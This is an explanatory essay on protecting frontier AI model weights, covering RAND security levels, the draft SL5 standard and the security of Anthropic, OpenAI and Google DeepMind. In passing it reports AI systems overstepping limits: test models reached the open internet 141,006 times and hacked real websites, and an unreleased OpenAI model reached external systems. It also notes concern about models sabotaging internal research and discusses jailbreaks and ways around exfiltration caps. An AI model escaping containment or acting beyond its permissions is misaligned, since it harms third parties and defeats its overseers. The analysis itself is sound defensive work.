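The draft describes an isolated network, possibly spread over several sites, with smaller "weight enclaves" inside it. Only systems that need direct access to the weights go into an enclave, and each enclave must fit within one facility. Nobody may write and run code interactively in an enclave, because all code must first be tested and cryptographically signed. The surrounding network has looser rules, and AI models may run experiments there in confined environments. The rooms follow US standards for highly classified intelligence,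 with radio shielding and double-door entrances that stop people from slipping in behind staff.

As at SL4, hardware caps how much data can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues have not set the cap but suggest ways to work within it. The enclave could discard a model's written reasoning and release only its conclusions, or the protected model could write a high-level research plan for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out.

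This arrangement suits their main intended user, a company close to automating its own AI research. They argue that such a company would increasingly get value from its best models through internal research instead of sales to customers. The network therefore has no publicly accessible parts, which avoids the SL4 problem with customer traffic but doesn't solve it. A company that wants to sell the same model widely would still need something like RAND's sealed device.

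Thiergart and colleagues say that training across several sites may be infeasible, because enclaves aren't allowed to connect directly to each other and any transfer above the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. They speculate that updates could be carried between sites once a day. They don't know whether suitable chips will arrive in time or whether a company's certification of its own buildings would provide much assurance. Reliably detecting sabotaged training data is also an unsolved research problem.

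The SL5 Task Force (2026) still listed the standard as version 0.1 after an update on June 4. Prototypes are also at an early stage. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, includes prototypes for whole computing clusters among the expected results, and the Intelligence Security Lab is developing highly secure clusters, according to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*. Official guidance is just beginning. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft from NIST, the US standards agency, offers only "basic recommendations".

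The schedule may be too slow for the Task Force's purpose. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, thinks AI research will probably reach the thresholds for automation before anyone achieves SL5 on the default path.

### Can anything stop a top state operation?

Some experts told RAND that nothing could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, gives their view some support. It reached an isolated site, reportedly with the help of a mole and compromised suppliers, so a state can reach even a network that is cut off from the internet.

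But Stuxnet only had to get a small program in, whereas someone stealing weights has to get a huge file out, and a slow cable limits even a skilled attacker. This is the best reason to think that SL5 would make a difference. However, if spies copied an encrypted disc on its way between two enclaves, they would only need to get the key out, and a 256-bit key is just 32 bytes, small enough that it could pass under any output limit.

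SL5 could also be useful even if the pessimists are right that a state which tries hard enough will eventually get in. A company that can stop ordinary state espionage forces a state to use up one of its few OC5 operations, with no guarantee of success.

All of this assumes a foreign attacker. RAND warns that protecting weights will be significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations. Such a government could send soldiers into the building to take the weights, and the output limit would not prevent that.

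### When small attackers have AI tools

RAND's attacker classes assume that ability comes with people, time and money. AI weakens that connection. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, and that a week later OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted vendors and researchers. OpenAI's model has fewer guardrails than the standard version, which makes it better at finding flaws in code, and OpenAI considered it too unsafe to release to the public immediately. This suggests that the abilities are no longer confined to large teams of experts, though it doesn't show that criminals have used such tools against an AI company.

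RAND scored access to large numbers of zero-days at 1 for every attacker class up to OC3, so only SL4 and SL5 had to plan for it. If an OC3 group of ten people can now find such flaws with a model, that score rises, and by RAND's own rule the matching defences, such as SL4's four independent layers, belong at SL3. SL3 also allows up to seven days to install critical updates on production systems, which is a long time if a model can quickly turn a published fix into an attack.

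AI helps much less with planting an employee, tampering with a shipment of chips or getting past armed guards than with attacking software. A small group might therefore match an OC4 operation at attacking software but remain at OC1 for entering a building. RAND's single scale can't describe such an attacker. Until RAND revises it, a company aiming for SL3 would be wise to adopt software defences from SL4 before spending money on the physical ones.

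Defenders can use the same models and may get them first, though that head start lasts only while the weights stay secret. OpenAI planned to expand its access programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to Tech Brew. Such access could make it easier to meet SL4's requirement for staff who can find zero-days.

IFP expects attackers to exploit new tools faster than defenders, who have to evaluate, approve and coordinate changes before deploying them to critical systems. SL4's mandatory review periods lengthen this process. Slow cables and sealed hardware reduce the disadvantage because they don't depend on finding every flaw before attackers do, but they are also among the measures that take longest to build.

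## How close the leading AI companies are

When a company announces that it has reached a security level, the public mostly has to judge the claim from the company's description of its own defences and from guesses by people who work with the company. An outside audit would be better evidence, and a test in which a skilled team with an employee's credentials tried to break in and failed would be better still.

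Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, but little in it has been tested publicly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed only the section on automated AI research in the February 2026 report. Anthropic also commissions an outside review roughly once a year, but this checks whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether its defences work. The blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

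In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human attempts to get past the company's biological weapons filters in all 24 comparisons. The comparisons tested whether users can trick the model, so they are not evidence of whether anyone can steal it.

### ASL-3 is not SL3

Anthropic has its own scale of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, whose numbers don't correspond to RAND's. Claude Opus 4 was the first model it released under ASL-3, as described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The ASL-3 protections were meant to secure the weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, but not against states that specifically target the company or against about ten other groups with state-like resources.

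The contentious part of Anthropic's standard was which insiders it excluded. Until May 2025, it excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On May 14, the same month it released Opus 4, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic (2026) calls this "a minor revision" in its policy change log.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders. Its February 2026 Risk Report defines these as insiders who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights, whatever their skill. The insiders in RAND's OC3 category, which SL3 is meant to stop, also have significant access. ASL-3 therefore leaves out most of the insiders that SL3 should stop, and mainly covers employees who would first have to break into such systems.

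Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still gives the reasons for the change. For biological weapons, the company worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past the filters, was more likely to cause that than theft of the weights. It also thought the few employees who could steal them added little to the risk. For automated AI research, its main concern was models sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require a theft.

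The argument about jailbreaks is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic can fix a jailbreak but can't recall weights that a thief has posted online, where anyone can use them without safeguards. The argument about numbers depends on how few people have access. At Nevo's illustrative 2% risk per person, the chance of at least one thief among 50 people with access is already 64%.

Critics also objected that outsiders couldn't tell how many employees the exclusion covered. If "systems that process model weights" includes every way of working with the weights except a tightly restricted interface, the exclusion could cover much of the technical staff. A criminal group that hacks one of those employees gets the same access as the employee, so a company that isn't protected against the employee is unlikely to be well protected against the group.

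Critics also asked whether Anthropic's promise covered attacks by staff at the cloud companies whose data centres run its models, since some of them may be able to reach the weights. One reply was that the May 2025 change had already excluded this threat. The critics thought that calling an Amazon or Google employee an Anthropic "insider" stretched the word too far, and that an explicit exception for cloud providers would be more honest. Such an exception may be justified, since a large cloud company has a lot to lose if it is caught stealing from a customer, but stating it would at least let readers of the policy know about it.

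In February 2026, Anthropic gave a plainer reason for leaving out sophisticated insiders and states, writing that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". SL3 includes defending against insiders, so Anthropic was by its own account below SL3 at that point.

### The controls Anthropic reports

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it promised in *Activating ASL3 Protections* to keep improving its defences against "more sophisticated insider threats". Some of the controls it has listed since closely match RAND's measures for SL3, even though the ASL-3 standard doesn't claim to stop these insiders.

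| RAND's measure at SL3 | Anthropic's public account |
|---|---|
| Several people approve sensitive actions | In use: a second employee approves requests for access to the weights |
| Output limit | In use: network limits slow down large transfers, but the list gives no figure |
| Monitoring for unusual behaviour | In use: central logs with automated detection |
| Permitted interfaces | On the October 2024 list of planned controls, but not on the February 2026 list |
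| Decoy copies of the weights | On the October 2024 list, but not on the February 2026 list |
| At most 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the type of access | No figure on either list |

The February list covers only ten "notable" controls, and Anthropic redacted some details, so a control missing from the list may well exist. The gaps still matter because an output limit with no stated number could be anything from RAND's 1% a year to a cap that lets someone steal the weights in a weekend.

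Several other controls partly address the objection about hacked employees. Staff with special privileges must log in again every hour, only approved devices can connect, and stolen credentials don't work from outside approved network locations. These controls do little to stop an employee using their own approved laptop, but that employee would still need the second approver's consent and be subject to the transfer limit.

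An incident from 2026 gives a rough idea of how well Anthropic detects misuse of its models. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used them for work outside their assignments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block biological weapons requests. Anthropic learned about the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, and nobody took any weights.

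In another case, models under test had open internet access 141,006 times when they should not have, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. According to thezvi, Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review, which it started after similar trouble at OpenAI. These were containment failures, not insider thefts, but a company that doesn't know a test machine is online could also overlook a way for weights to get out.

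Anthropic also reviews records of how its staff use its models. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this offline monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters as of the August report.

### From a promise to a recommendation

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. It now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives a RAND security level as an example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the company had hoped to work with governments on safeguards that are difficult for one company to achieve alone.

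Anthropic's current policy lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. RAND's SL4 appears only in the industry column. Anthropic recommends security roughly at that level for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could fully automate AI research or at least double the pace of AI progress.

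For the second kind, the industry column also covers insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". Controls should stop even the most privileged employees from getting around the company's rules on using its own models. This is broader than RAND's concern with theft, because an executive could misuse a model inside the company without stealing it. thezvi welcomed both recommendations in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

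But Anthropic says it cannot unconditionally commit to following them on its own. It promises to delay development if it has a model that can automate AI research, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and no strong argument yet that it has contained the risk. It also promises to match its competitors' protections if all those with such models have strong ones. Neither condition is likely to hold in a close race.

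The argument for companies acting together on security is reasonable. If three companies have similar models, a state can steal from whichever guards its weights worst, so extra spending by the other two achieves little. The argument is less convincing for a company with a clear lead, because its weights are the ones worth stealing. Anthropic's promise to delay follows the same logic, although the company decides for itself whether it is in the lead.

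Anthropic's own column contains no RAND level. For automated research, it includes ambitious security research and detailed monitoring of AI development. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) sets dates for this work, though the policy describes such goals as public targets, not hard commitments. By January 2027, the company wants to have central records of all critical development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. By July 2027, it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements.

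The most relevant project for SL4 and SL5 is a prototype of how Anthropic's work would look under extreme security, including isolated networks. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows how the plans changed. In February, the company was also considering a study of using confidential computing throughout a model's development, but this was not one of the two projects it had started by April. In May, it delayed the prototype's first phase from May to September to concentrate on more ordinary improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

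By October, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the project's main aims. It had run real workloads in prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. However, it had not focused on the physical security in the original plan. The work is progress towards knowing how much isolation would reduce productivity, but a prototype doesn't protect the weights the company uses every day.

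### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI sets out its main approach to severe risks in its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and tightened network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). It did so because an unreleased model had reached external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. The company also said it was rewriting its safety rules.

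OpenAI tightened these limits on network access to contain its models, but they should also make it harder for a thief to get weights out of the research systems. They still fall short of the isolated network RAND describes, and they don't cover the copies of the weights used to serve customers. They also don't address theft by an employee with legitimate access to those copies.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used RAND's levels directly. It recommended security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Like Anthropic a year later, Google DeepMind made its own adoption of these measures depend partly on what the rest of the field did. The recommendations apply to models that reach certain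 abilities, so they don't show how secure Google's systems were.

Security leaders from these companies also contributed to the draft SL5 standard. Thiergart and colleagues thank the deputy head of information security at Anthropic, the head at OpenAI and a former head at Google DeepMind, but note that being listed doesn't imply endorsement of everything in the draft. It also doesn't commit their employers to SL5.

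### Guesses from outside

The best-known estimate of where the companies stand is Thiergart's informed guess in the May 2025 talk. Thiergart put most leading companies at "just finishing SL2" and on their way to SL3, with a few very advanced ones perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some much further behind. Thiergart was leading a task force that worked with the companies and so had better information than most people, but stressed that none of this was publicly stated.

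Even SL2 may have been too high a rating for some of the companies. Thiergart said in the talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, although RAND's SL2 list allows them only on servers. Thiergart also mentioned an engineer who had left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. That theft involved no weights, but it happened at a company that many people consider a leader in security.

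*AI 2027*, a scenario published the previous month by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), makes a similar forecast for the industry. Its fictional leading company is at SL2 in early 2026 and is working towards SL3, with protection against states still far off.

Anthropic's February 2026 admission is better evidence than either guess, because companies have little reason to understate their security. It is also consistent with both guesses, because a company that has many SL3 measures but can't yet stop its trusted staff is somewhere between SL2 and SL3. Security may have improved since then, particularly after the summer's incidents, but the deadline for Anthropic's main list of improvements is more than six months away.

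### Regulators ask for a target, not a level

Regulators have adopted RAND's idea of specifying which attackers security should stop, but not its five levels. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The Code doesn't assign a RAND level to any model. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their approach to securing unreleased weights, but it doesn't set a fixed security level either.

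OpenAI (2026) says its governance framework explains how it meets both sets of rules. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which also covers the protection of weights. Companies can therefore comply while defending against different attackers, which RAND hoped to avoid by publishing fixed lists.

### Should companies aim for SL5?

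The case for SL5 rests mainly on automated AI research. If a model can do the work of a company's researchers, a state that steals it gets a research workforce along with a product. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly do this work as early as the beginning of 2027, and OpenAI says it expects automated researchers by 2028. SL4 is designed to protect against ordinary state espionage, but a model that can automate research would probably attract one of the few top-priority operations that a state can run each year.

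*The Checklist*, an essay about what success in AI safety would involve, proposes defending against all but the most sophisticated state attacks at the stage when AI begins to transform the economy. It also predicts that the weights will become one of the most sought-after resources in the world. A commenter objected that this is when the most sophisticated attacks become likely. The objection seems right to the extent that the plan depends on that prediction being wrong.

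Some supporters of SL5 add that theft is only part of the danger. Foreign agents who break into a company's cluster could use its computers and models for weapons research without copying anything. Thiergart emphasised sabotage because, once AI research accelerates itself, a company that loses weeks to a hidden attack might never catch up. Rivals would then have a motive to attack even if their models were equally good. SL5 would therefore remain useful if China caught up, although measures such as output limits would do little against sabotage.

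One supporter of SL5 describes its goal as an 80–90% chance that a top-priority Chinese operation fails to steal the weights over two years. Critics with a security background reply that no known measures could protect a file in daily use that well. Even if they could, an 85% chance of stopping each of two states acting independently would mean about a 72% chance of stopping both.

The critics also predict that companies would never accept the real requirements, especially isolation and trusted suppliers, and would adopt weaker ones under the same name. The critics would rather prepare for the consequences of a theft. Such preparation is sensible as a backup, but it is hard to say what would help much against a state that had copied an automated research workforce.

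The most practical objection to SL5 is that it would slow companies down. A company that adopts it alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival, whose weights would then be the most worth stealing. Thiergart supports SL5 but concedes that government clearances take too long for AI companies, that strict compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much, and that few leading engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. Thiergart proposes designing new security methods for the industry and having governments reward companies that use them, for instance with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules.

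The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 may fall a year or two after the models that need SL5 arrive. That is a reason to start the slow work now, even for a company that hasn't decided whether it will ever switch to SL5.

A company also doesn't have to protect everything at the same level. According to thezvi, Anthropic already has a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it intends only for internal use. Customers wouldn't use such a model, so the company could put it on an isolated network without closing its public service. The isolation would burden its own researchers, and Anthropic built its prototype partly to find out by how much.
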